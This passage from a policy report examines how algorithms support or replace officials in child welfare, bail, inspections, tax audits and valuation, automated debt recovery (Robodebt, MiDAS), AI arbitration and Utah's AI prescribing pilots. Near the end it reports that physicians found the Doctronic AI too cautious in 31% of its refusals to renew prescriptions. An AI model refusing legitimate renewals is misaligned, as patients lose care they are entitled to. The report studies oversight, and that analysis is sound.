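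The discussion notes suggest how this happened. When a score was available, teams more often mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family. Almost all the benefits came in difficult cases, such as those where teams recorded uncertainty in their notes. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what the new allegation meant in light of it. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the notes vary in quality.

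State law did not allow a group in which the algorithm decided alone, so the researchers simulated investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores, using assumptions that favoured the algorithm. Teams with the score did slightly better than this simulation under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper's claim that people and the algorithm together outperformed either one alone is therefore well supported for the comparison with workers alone, but only tentative for the comparison with the algorithm alone. In the simulation, relying on the algorithm alone was also less fair, because it would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers investigated without it, with no sign that this would have prevented more harm.

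### What workers did when the scores were wrong

Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a similar risk score, from 1 to 20. Because of a software fault, the system wrongly read some of a family's records as zero for part of the calculation, so workers sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. No ethics board would let researchers introduce such errors deliberately. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later compared the scores workers saw with the correct ones, using data on 11,802 reports from before and after the county introduced the tool.

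The county strongly encouraged workers to investigate the highest-risk families, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close such a case without investigating. Workers investigated 66% of all cases the screen flagged as highest-risk, but only 57% of those it flagged by mistake. They did better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and only about 30% of the others.

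The workers used the score without depending on it. After the tool arrived, they investigated 71% of the highest-risk cases, up from 58%, while the share of all cases they investigated stayed at about 45%. Because their decisions changed, ignoring the score completely cannot explain why they resisted its errors.

De-Arteaga and colleagues say this is partly because the workers heard the call, could open the same records that the software was misreading, and had learned to screen cases before the tool existed. A judge who gets a faulty score and can't easily inspect the record behind it might not do as well. The study also can't show that the workers noticed any errors. They may just have reached their own view from better information and given the score less weight when it differed.

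### Do officials ignore good advice, or does the advice add little?

Most scores have had small effects in court. A pooled analysis of 22 observational studies, cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found lower odds of both incarceration and reoffending after courts adopted scores. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. The Wisconsin trial had a much stronger design and found no improvement in decisions.

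If officials were ignoring good advice, the score alone should outperform them. That fits the results from the mid-Atlantic city, where most judges worsened outcomes by departing from the algorithm, and the New York bail simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which a more sophisticated model ranked defendants better than judges had.

In the Wisconsin court, the recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) matched what the judge would have done anyway in seven cases out of ten. Where they differed, the PSA was no more accurate than the judge overall. The judge already had the defendant's criminal record, and the PSA's tally of a handful of facts from that record apparently added little to what the judge knew. If the judge had followed the PSA more often, the result would mostly have been more needless bail.

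So each explanation is right in some places, and an office can find out which applies to it by comparing the score with its officials at the same release or investigation rate, as Angelova and colleagues did. If the score ranks people better than the officials do, the office has a problem with overrides. If it doesn't, the office needs a better score, or one that does a different job, which might be saving officials time. Workers could have found almost everything in the Colorado score themselves, but they didn't have time to, which seems to be why the score helped.

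Officials also sometimes seem to ignore scores because they have other goals. A Virginia judge who showed mercy to a young offender may have believed the score but thought other things mattered more. Training judges to trust the score would not change such a decision, although clearer sentencing law might.

Officials can also follow advice for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation raised the rate of lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges from blame if a released defendant reoffended. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much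 more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote and returned to normal shortly afterwards, with little change in pretrial misconduct. A county that wants its judges to release more low-risk people might therefore achieve more by giving them an explicit recommendation than by making the risk score more accurate.

### Is there automation bias?

In their March 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest judges rely too much on risk scores. They cite the frequent overrides and the scores' declining influence over time in Virginia. They think this should calm fears, especially among lawyers, that such tools cause automation bias. They attribute those fears to Ruschemeier and Hondrich (2024), who wrote about automation bias in public administration, and to Romeo and Conti (2025), who reviewed research on it.

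The review is persuasive about how judges in American criminal courts usually treat risk scores. But frequent overrides don't rule out automation bias. A judge could reject good advice in half the cases and accept bad advice without thought in the rest. One would expect to find this in Albright's borderline cases, where a recommendation moved decisions considerably. A direct test would look at what officials do when the score is wrong, and of these studies only the one in Allegheny County had a record of faulty scores. Workers there resisted many of the errors but still investigated more than half of the families the system had flagged by mistake.

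Those workers had also done the job for years without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool arrived would be as good at recognising when a score is wrong. Nobody has answered that yet, and every year fewer of the people making these decisions will have learned to make them without a score.

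## When AI chooses what inspectors examine or values it for them

Most inspectorates have far more sites than they can visit. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024) reports that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the millions of workplaces they oversee. The only decision they make about the rest is not to visit them.

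An AI can choose what inspectors examine by ranking the sites. It can also estimate something an official would otherwise judge on the spot, such as what a house is worth. Senegal's tax administration has tried both uses in large field experiments. The algorithm did worse than officials at choosing firms to audit but much better at valuing property.

### What ranking gains and what it hides

Suppose a city has 1,000 restaurants, 100 of which have a serious hygiene violation, and its inspectors can make 100 visits a year. If they pick restaurants at random, they will find about ten violations. Suppose a program then uses past records to sort the restaurants into a high-risk group of 200, where 30% have a violation, and a low-risk group of 800, where 5% do. If inspectors make all 100 visits in the high-risk group, they will find about 30 violations, three times as many with the same staff.

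The program doesn't have to be very accurate to achieve this. Most of the high-risk restaurants are clean, and 40 of the 100 violations are in the low-risk group, which nobody inspects.

That second fact becomes a problem if conditions change. If the violation rate in the low-risk group tripled to 15%, the city could not detect the increase, and the program's data would not reflect it, without inspecting that group. This is the selective labels problem again. Owners who worked out that they were in the low-risk group could also stop worrying about inspections.

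The city can guard against this by making some of its visits at random. If it spends 20 of its 100 visits on randomly chosen low-risk restaurants, it will find about 25 violations instead of 30. The city would learn little from those 20 visits in one year, since it would expect one violation at the old rate and three at the new one. Over five years, it would expect five or 15, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. A city that expects faster change would need more random visits.

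### Ranking by risk or by benefit

Random visits can also show whether inspections do any good. OSHA chose some workplaces in one of its inspection programmes at random, which let Johnson, Levine and Toffel compare similar workplaces with and without a visit. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), they found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a drop of 9%. Their earlier study of random inspections in California found a similar drop in injury rates and a 26% drop in the cost of injuries.

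OSHA tends to give priority to workplaces that have had high injury rates. Those workplaces may have become safer since, or a visit may not change much there. Suppose a foundry is expected to have 30 serious injuries over five years and an inspection would prevent one of them, while a warehouse is expected to have 15 and an inspection would prevent four. A ranking by risk puts the foundry first, but inspecting the warehouse would prevent more injuries. To rank by benefit, an agency has to estimate what would happen without a visit, and assigning inspections at random gives it the evidence for that estimate.

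Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to estimate these benefits. They calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as it did by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would help most. Inspecting those with the most predicted injuries would have prevented nearly as many. An agency without the data to estimate benefits could therefore get most of the gain by predicting injuries well.

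The 9% drop in injuries was observed, but the doubling comes from a simulation that assumes inspectors would follow the ranking and employers would respond as similar employers had before.

Tax researchers have made similar calculations. Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues estimate in *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning* that Italy could detect up to 38% more evasion by replacing the least promising 10% of its audits with ones an algorithm chose. This gain is also simulated, and the algorithm had to learn from audits officials had selected. In *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, Lacoste and Farooq (2025) propose ranking Pakistani taxpayers by the revenue an audit would recover, its effect on the tax they pay later, and its cost.

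### Who controls the list

*How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial in Boston of what happens when restaurant inspectors can ignore an algorithm's ranking. The trial compared the inspectors' own choices with those of two algorithms. One ranked restaurants by their average number of past violations. The other was a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and also used data from the review site Yelp. In theory, the random forest could make inspections 40% more efficient.

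A later draft, *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (2022), gives the details. The inspectors were supposed to visit every restaurant twice a year but reached only 40% of them. In February and March 2016, they ranked the restaurants they planned to visit next. The city added the algorithms' top choices, shuffled the list, and asked the inspectors to work down it. The inspectors knew that the city had used data to add restaurants, but not that an algorithm had picked them.

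Inspectors visited only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants listed. Of those, the restaurants that only inspectors had ranked highly averaged 6.8 violation points, on a scale where a minor defect counts as one point and a risk of food-borne illness as five. The algorithms' choices averaged about five points more. The simple average of past violations did about as well as the random forest, although the trial was too small to rule out a large difference.

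Inspectors visited 58% of the restaurants that only they had ranked highly, but less than 30% of those that only an algorithm had ranked highly. Their most common explanation was that the algorithms ignored distance. But Glaeser and colleagues found that a restaurant chosen by an algorithm was often closer than the one inspectors visited next. The inspectors' choices also did not do significantly better at reaching overdue restaurants or serious violations. The published version, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023), concludes that the better predictions did not lead to better decisions.

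If the unvisited restaurants were like the visited ones, switching ten visits from inspectors' choices to an algorithm's would have uncovered about 50 more violation points. Nobody can check that assumption, because the unvisited restaurants had no inspections during the trial. The comparison may also be a little unfair to the inspectors, because they ranked restaurants in the order they planned to visit them, not necessarily by expected violations. A restaurant's past violations depend partly on how strict its previous inspectors were.

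Kim and colleagues also interviewed 55 inspection departments, and all of them gave inspectors considerable authority over where to go. This can be reasonable. One manager said that restaurants near a baseball stadium may need more visits just before the season starts, which software might miss. Under an arrangement that Boston did not test, a department could use that knowledge without letting inspectors ignore the ranking. For every 20 visits, it might require 12 from the top of the list and two at random, and leave six to the inspector. If it recorded how each visit was chosen, it would soon know whether inspectors found more on the visits they chose than on those the algorithm chose.

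### Choosing firms to audit in Senegal

Tax inspectors in Senegal used to choose all the firms they audited. From 2018, the tax administration used a risk formula to choose about half of the audits in the participating offices. In *How to target enforcement at scale?*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2022) explain how they designed the formula.

1. They combined firms' tax returns with records from customs, government purchasing and the firms' trading partners.
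2. They looked for discrepancies, such as a firm that declared lower sales than those records implied, and for anomalies, such as an unusually low profit margin for that kind of business.
3. They scored each warning sign and weighted it by their own judgement. Discrepancies counted for more, because an anomaly may only mean that a firm had a bad year.
4. They added up the last four years of scores and selected the highest-scoring firms in each tax office.

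They did not train the formula on past audits, partly because few results were available in digital form. They also wanted a formula that inspectors could understand. For some of the desk audits, they picked firms at random.

Inspectors could tell which cases they had not chosen because their spreadsheets labelled those cases "New methods". The administration told inspectors to work through all their cases in a set order but could not enforce this.

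Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025) report in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* that inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out audits the formula selected than those they selected themselves. The formula's audits also detected 47% less evasion, were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

The size of the gap in evasion is uncertain because the estimate has changed widely. In 2024, Brockmeyer reported that both methods detected similar amounts. An earlier version of the 2025 paper by Bachas and colleagues put the gap at 89%. The World Bank has since checked the revised version, and Reyes Retana and Smith (2026), in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, reproduced all its main tables and figures. That check makes a calculation error less likely, but it doesn't establish that the revised method is the best one. The formula did not detect more evasion than the inspectors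 in any version.

Audits that never happen can account for part of such a gap. Suppose inspectors carry out 80 of every 100 audits they choose and 63 of every 100 the formula chooses. Even if each completed audit found the same amount of evasion, the formula's audits would find about 21% less in total. An office that runs a similar trial should therefore report the evasion found both per planned audit and per completed audit.

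Firm size may also matter. Inspectors usually avoided firms with low sales, while the formula treated low declared sales as a warning sign. A firm that hides half of its 100 million francs in sales is more dishonest than one that hides a twentieth of its 2 billion, but the second hides twice as much.

### Valuing property in Dakar

Property owners in Senegal pay an annual tax based on the rent their property could earn. Dakar has few reliable rent records, so officials had traditionally visited each property and estimated its rent using their judgement. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, tested alternatives during the city's first digital property census, which ran mainly from 2021 to 2023. They randomly divided 94 neighbourhoods, containing over 41,600 properties, into two groups.

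Officials set the property values in one group, while in the other they only recorded 18 features visible from the street, such as the type of wall cladding. An algorithm then valued each property in the second group using these features, its location and its built area, which the researchers measured from satellite images. The researchers also valued this group with a simpler algorithm that used none of the officials' entries. They treated licensed real estate assessors' valuations, which covered 2,289 of the properties, as the true values.

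| Method | Average error (million CFA francs) | Typical tax rate, cheapest fifth | Typical tax rate, most expensive fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials' judgement | About 8.5 | 3.8% | 1.7% |
| Algorithm with officials' entries | 4.7 | 6.7% | 5.2% |
| Algorithm without officials' entries | 3.7 | 5.4% | 6.6% |
| Correct values | 0 | 4.4% | 8.6% |

The algorithm with officials' entries cut the error by 45%, and the one without them cut it by 56%. Both also made the tax fairer. Officials typically valued the cheapest properties at 83% of their market value and the most expensive at 23%, so owners of expensive properties paid a lower rate than owners of cheap ones.

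Knebelmann and colleagues found that ignorance was a more likely cause of this pattern than bribery. When officials valued properties from photographs, with no owner to bribe them, they undervalued an expensive one by about as much as they did in the field. They also valued the same property 31% lower when the researchers told them its owner was retired. Some officials may have meant this as kindness, but the law requires them to estimate the market value.

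Removing human input improved accuracy because officials in the field often recorded the extra features wrongly, and their mistakes outweighed the value of the added information. Cladding caused the most trouble, probably because its six categories take technical knowledge to tell apart. When the assessors recorded the features, the fuller algorithm did better in tests, with an average error of 31% compared with 35% for the simpler one.

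The simpler algorithm still depended on assessors to count each building's floors. More advanced satellite images could supply building height instead, and the main results held when the researchers left height out.

The administration used the simpler algorithm's values to set real tax bills in the second group of neighbourhoods, and total payments were 15% higher than under officials' judgement.

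The officials' one advantage was that they were less likely to overvalue the cheapest fifth of properties, which both algorithms typically valued almost a quarter too high. The algorithms were still closer to the right value on average, but the officials' mistakes less often cost poorer owners money.

For a government that cares most about those owners, Knebelmann and colleagues propose that officials value the cheapest fifth of properties and the simpler algorithm value the rest. Their results for this split are simulated. The administration would have to predict which properties are in the cheapest fifth, and it would miss 17% of them. The owners of the missed properties would pay too much. Within that fifth, bills for similar homes would also vary more, because they would depend heavily on which official visited.

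### Why the algorithm won in one experiment and lost in the other

The researchers trained the property algorithm on expert valuations, which were not necessarily right. They hired assessors to value 4,916 properties and used a form of regression to find how values depended on location, size and other features. An assessor costs ten times as much per day as one of the officials, so the government could not afford to send one to every property. But the 4,916 valuations were enough to train an algorithm that could value the rest.

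The audit formula had nothing similar to learn from, because nobody knows how much tax a firm evades, and even an audit reveals only what the inspector finds. Training on past audits would not have solved this. Bachas and colleagues estimate that a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately, citing the limits of the data and the complexity of the task.

The property study used the assessors' values both to train the algorithms and to judge them, which may weaken its result. The researchers got almost the same results on properties they had kept out of the training. When they trained the algorithms on values from surveys of owners and tenants instead, the algorithms were less accurate but still tended to beat the officials. If the assessors all misjudged some kind of property in the same way, though, the algorithms would copy the mistake and the test would count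 it as correct.

The officials also differed in skill. Knebelmann and colleagues describe the audit inspectors, who usually specialised in an industry or an area, as highly skilled. The property officials were 268 temporary employees with four days of training. The algorithm that used officials' entries was significantly more accurate than officials' own valuations until the researchers excluded the worst 39% of officials. Neither a sheet of facts about property values nor experience in the field made officials more accurate.

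The inspectors probably knew things the formula left out, such as which firms had a reputation for hiding sales. The property officials knew less that was useful. When the researchers retrained the simpler algorithm with the officials' valuations as an extra input, the share of its estimates within 30% of the right value rose only from 58% to 63%. An office can run the same test before it designs a form for its staff. It should keep a human input only if adding it makes the algorithm more accurate on cases with known answers. The test should use entries made under normal working conditions, because experts' entries would have given the wrong result in Dakar.

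The two groups of officials also had different power over the result. Audit inspectors could leave the formula's cases undone, as Boston's inspectors did with their lists, while property officials entered a building's features and never saw the value the algorithm produced. The audit experiment therefore tested both the formula and the inspectors' willingness to follow it, while the property experiment tested mainly the algorithm. The inspectors probably didn't leave cases undone out of general hostility to algorithms, since 80% of the tax inspectors surveyed for the audit study favoured using data to choose audits. Because the experiments differed in all these ways at once, they can't show how much each difference contributed.

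The algorithms' outputs also had different legal uses. Senegal's law taxes a property's market rent, so an accurate estimate can go straight onto the bill. A high risk score is only a reason to examine a firm, and an inspector still has to prove that the firm broke the law. The IGC, a research centre that works on economic growth, describes a case in an Indian state where inspections guided by machine learning accurately identified companies that existed only on paper. This did not necessarily lead to more enforcement, because the signs the models had learned to detect did not fully match the violations that officials could act on.

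## When the system decides alone and people hear the appeals

Senegal's tax administration put an algorithm's property values on real tax bills without an official deciding what any individual house was worth. This is replacement, in which a person gets involved only if somebody objects.

This arrangement saves the most labour, because staff see only the contested cases. But it relies on the people affected to find the errors, and often very few of them try.

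### Why appeals correct so few errors

Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions, and 5% of them wrongly go against the person concerned. If 10% of those 5,000 people appeal and all of them win, appeals correct 500 decisions and lower the error rate only from 5% to 4.5%.

More generally, let *e* be the share of decisions that are wrong, *p* the share of wronged people who appeal, and *s* the share of those appeals that succeed. Then

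share still wrong after appeals = *e* × (1 − *p* × *s*)

Appeals would cut the error rate from 5% to 1% only if *p* × *s* were 80%, for example if about nine in ten wronged people appealed and nine in ten of them won. In the Los Angeles debt cases, only 6% of defendants respond to the claim. If the same share appealed against wrong decisions, 4.7% of decisions would stay wrong even if every appeal succeeded.

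People may not appeal because the sum is small, the notice is confusing, or they never received it. Almost nobody appeals against an error in their own favour. For example, a Dakar owner whose expensive house is on the tax roll at a quarter of its value has no reason to complain.

Appeals also give an office a poor estimate of its error rate. In the example, the office reverses 500 of 100,000 decisions, so a manager might think that 0.5% are wrong, when the true rate is 5%. Suppose 1% of the people with correct decisions also appeal, and lose. The office then hears 1,450 appeals and allows about 34% of them, far above the true error rate. To get a reliable estimate, the office would have to check a random sample of all decisions.

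### The German model

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act (reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*) lets a machine issue a complete official decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion is a choice about what to do once the facts are known, such as whether to waive a late fee. A margin of assessment is room to judge whether the facts meet a vague condition, such as whether a candidate is suitable for a post.

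The first condition forces lawmakers to consider each kind of decision before an agency automates it. It also fits GDPR Article 22, which exempts automated decisions that a law authorises. The second condition limits automation to questions with one right answer. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, describe the hoped-for result, in which civil servants concentrate on atypical cases and on tasks that need judgment and empathy.

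Tax assessments are the main example. Since 2017, Germany's Fiscal Code has let tax offices assess a return entirely by machine unless there is a reason for an official to handle it. Taxpayers can give such a reason by writing in a free-text field on the return, for instance to explain an unusual deduction. The software flags other returns for officials, and the law also requires the office to pick some at random for a full check. A taxpayer who disagrees with the assessment usually has a month to object.

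This is a much better design than appeals alone. The free-text field lets people reach an official before the decision, with one sentence and no legal argument. The random checks can find errors in the taxpayer's favour. But the line between rules and judgement is less clear than section 35a suggests, since it is often debatable whether an expense was for work. Section 35a itself also doesn't require the data to be correct.

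### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme automated the recovery of welfare overpayments, some dating back to 2010. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*, the Department of Human Services took each person's yearly income from tax records and divided it by 26. If the result didn't match what the person had reported, the system automatically raised a debt. Staff used to investigate such mismatches first, but the scheme removed that step and left recipients to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips several years old.

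The averaging was wrong for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging spreads the earnings over all 26 fortnights of the year, at A$1,000 each, so the student appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits.

The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That is roughly A$4,000 per person. Officials had warned in early 2015 that averaging might need new legislation. But the Cabinet proposal did not disclose the plan to use averaging, according to the Law Society Journal. A rule like Germany's would have made that omission much harder, because the department would have needed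 a law permitting the decisions.

Some people appealed and won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging while the scheme continued. Each ruling settled one person's debt, but the department kept applying the same rule to everyone else. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) dates heavy public criticism to the end of 2016, almost three years before the government announced in November 2019 that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging. That month, the government also conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt, against Deanna Amato, was invalid.

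### Michigan's fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, it could make a fraud finding without a staff member deciding the case. OPEN MINDS's *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state upheld fraud in only 8% of appeals. The state later reviewed the automated findings and found that 93% were wrong. Some innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

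The 93% error rate applies to the fraud findings, not to all benefit claims, so the system's precision, as the term is used in document review, was 7%. The success rate of appeals can differ from the true error rate, but here the two were close, and the success rate should have alarmed the agency early. However, the state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time.

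One cause was a major fault in how the $47 million system imported data, according to records obtained by the Detroit Free Press and described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. The system often accused people without having all the information it needed. Even complete records could only have shown that someone was overpaid. Fraud also requires intent to deceive, which comparing wage records can't establish.

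The agency stopped the automatic findings in August 2015, after claimants sued it in federal court. It agreed to reforms in 2017 and paid $20 million to settle a class action in 2022, according to Bridge Michigan.

### Wrong rule, wrong data or missing review

The two failures had overlapping causes, and each cause needs a different remedy.

| Cause | Robodebt | MiDAS | What could have exposed it early |
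|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rule | Spread a year's income evenly over 26 fortnights | Treated mismatched records as fraud | Trying the rule on people with irregular work |
| Wrong data | Less important, since a correct yearly total still produced a false debt | A faulty import left out information | Comparing the system's records with the original files |
| Missing review | Staff no longer investigated before raising a debt | Nobody decided the individual case | Rechecking a random sample of finished decisions |

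IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a summary of the Royal Commission's key message that there should have been a human in the loop. Michigan's records suggest that this would not have been enough. Besides the automated findings, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency had about 28,000 fraud cases that the computer had identified but staff had handled to some extent. By May 2017 it had rechecked 14,454 of these and reversed 47.5%, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

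That is about half the error rate of the fully automated cases, but still far too high, and staff may have handled different kinds of case. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a person's quarterly wages, much as Robodebt averaged yearly income. Staff who apply a wrong rule make the same mistake as the computer, so an Australian official who divided yearly income by 26 would have raised the same unlawful debts, though more slowly.

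The slowness of human staff does limit the damage from a wrong rule. A few hundred staff would have applied it to far fewer people before somebody successfully challenged it. An office that automates a decision loses this protection, so it needs to test the rule more thoroughly than it would for human staff.

### An AI arbitrator that still needs a human one

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to let a private decision-maker settle it instead of a court. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association announced an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone, with no witnesses (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*). The AI arbitrator does not decide any case alone. The association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* describes four steps in the process.

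1. Both parties submit their claims and evidence, having agreed to use the system.
2. Each party confirms that the AI has summarised its submissions accurately.
3. The AI analyses the claims and evidence, applies the law, and drafts an award that cites the record.
4. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it where necessary, and issues the award.

Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* explains that the human arbitrator can edit or challenge anything in the draft and remains responsible for the result. The association advertises that this cuts costs by 35% to 45% and time by 20% to 25%. How close the AI comes to replacing the arbitrator depends on how often the arbitrator changes who wins or how much they get. If that almost never happens, the AI is effectively deciding the disputes.

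The second step is worth copying elsewhere because it lets everyone check for errors before the decision, when they are easier to correct, rather than leaving errors to be found by the few people who appeal. If Robodebt's recipients had been able to correct their fortnightly income before a debt existed, many of the false debts might never have arisen. However, a party can only confirm the summary of its own case and may not notice a mistake in how the AI applies the law. The human arbitrator has to catch that mistake, since courts will rarely overturn an arbitration award for a legal error.

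### Releasing a system in stages

Utah is testing AI prescribing in a way that a tax office or court could adapt. On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI prescribes treatments for mild to moderate acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) and KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describe three stages.

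| Stage | Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | About the next 500 | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them |
| 3 | Everyone after that | Reviews a sample every week |

Other accounts end the second stage at the 500th patient overall. In every stage, the AI can choose only from a list of topical treatments that the company has approved in advance. Patients check in weekly, and those who aren't improving go to a clinician. These safeguards reduce the harm from an error even if no physician notices it.

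The first stage can reveal common errors but not rare ones. If physicians find no serious error in 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. If they find none in 600, it could still be as high as 0.5%. An error that harms one patient in 1,000 would more likely than not be absent from the first 600. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier cases, but that figure doesn't show how serious the disagreements were.

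The stages also depend on the number of patients rather than on results. An office that copied this model should decide in advance what error rate would send the system back to the previous stage.

Utah's older pilot shows how slow such a release can be. Since January 2026, the service Doctronic has handled renewal requests for about 190 medicines. It must complete at least 250 refills in each of nine drug classes, or 2,250 in all, to leave the first phase, according to Deseret News (2026). Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that by September the AI had completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests. At that pace, the first phase would take almost three years.

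Doctronic says its AI agrees with doctors 97% of the time. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the first physician to review each case agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and the 97% includes every renewal that either physician found appropriate. Because the second physician saw only cases the first had not agreed with, the second review could only raise the agreement rate. A fairer test would also send a second physician a random sample of the cases where the first agreed with the AI. According to Nonalgorithmic, two physicians both disagreed with the AI on 13 renewals that raised safety concerns.

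When the AI declined to renew, physicians thought it was too cautious 31% of the time, and the company says it can tune the system to approve more. That could help patients, but the existing reviews would not cover the changed system, so the office should return any system to the first stage after a change like this.

In April, Utah's medical licensing board asked for the pilot's suspension. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every decision, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). That answer was reasonable at the time, but it will no longer apply once the second phase begins.

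### Delay and human error also harm people

The best argument for replacement is that the human process may be slow and careless. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) makes this argument about prescriptions. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and new patients can wait weeks or months. Doctors who cover for colleagues often approve renewals from a queue without looking closely at recent tests, and most states already let pharmacists give emergency refills based on dispensing history alone. Requiring the AI to have full medical records would therefore hold it to a standard that several ordinary channels don't meet.

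The memorandum acknowledges that the comparison is incomplete. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Missing test results matter most in long-term illness. The memorandum cites an estimate that links 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed, but only some of those patients were waiting for a renewal.

The harm from delay can still outweigh the benefit of greater accuracy. Suppose 10,000 people make valid benefit claims. Staff take eight weeks and wrongly refuse 3%, while a system answers the same day and wrongly refuses 5%. The system wrongly refuses 200 more people but saves 80,000 weeks of waiting, or 400 weeks for each extra refusal. It does less harm overall unless one wrongful refusal is worse than 50 people each waiting eight weeks. If people who are wrongly refused can get the decision corrected quickly,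 the case for the system is very strong.

Human review of every case may not reduce errors. If an AI is right 95% of the time, and the reviewer from the earlier example catches half its errors but wrongly reverses 3% of its right answers, together they get 5.35% of cases wrong. With no reviewer, and if only a tenth of wronged people appeal, 4.5% of cases end up wrong.

None of this justifies Robodebt or MiDAS. The people they targeted were not waiting for an answer, and nobody would have suffered if the agencies had taken another month to check whether a debt existed. An office should give much more weight to speed when people are asking it for something than when it wants to take something from them.

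### When replacement is defensible

These failures and trials suggest six conditions for letting a system decide alone, in addition to legal permission.

1. The rule gives one right answer, and the office publishes it. Robodebt's Royal Commission recommended making such rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine. An outsider could have found the flaw in dividing by 26 within minutes.
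2. The system has every fact that the rule depends on. Researchers whom Nonalgorithmic quotes on the Utah pilot put the danger well: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."
3. The office has measured the error rate on a random sample of its own decisions. If 20 of 400 are wrong, the true rate is probably between 3% and 8%.
4. The office can undo the harm. Refunds could not do this for everyone in Australia, where the Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Collecting nothing until an appeal is over makes a mistake easier to reverse.
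5. The person gets a notice in plain language that gives the decision, the facts behind it and the way to object.
6. An appeal costs less than the sum at stake and reaches someone who can change the result. If it reveals a fault in the rule, the office rechecks everyone the rule affected.

The conditions are stricter in some cases than in others. An office might accept a 2% error rate for parking fines, where a mistake costs little and the driver can send a photograph, but not for fraud findings. An appeal is little use to a patient who has already been harmed, so compensation matters too. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company could not be liable for malpractice and capped most claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah office proposed deleting the first provision and lifting the cap for renewals. It worried that such terms could be read in a lawsuit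 as limiting the duties of care it expects the company to assume.

Default judgments in Los Angeles would fail the last condition no matter how accurate the AI became, because so few defendants respond that the right to appeal would protect hardly any of them.

An agency that can't provide a usable appeal can still automate decisions in applicants' favor. It could let the system approve benefit claims immediately and send every proposed refusal to an official. Applicants wouldn't need to appeal the automatic approvals, and the agency could use random checks to estimate how much the mistaken ones cost.

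## Setting up, testing and monitoring the human check

Most of the arrangements an office can choose from, and many laws, rely on a reviewer to catch the AI's mistakes. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, has made the best-known objection to these laws, arguing that people often can't catch those mistakes.

### Green's criticism and the replies

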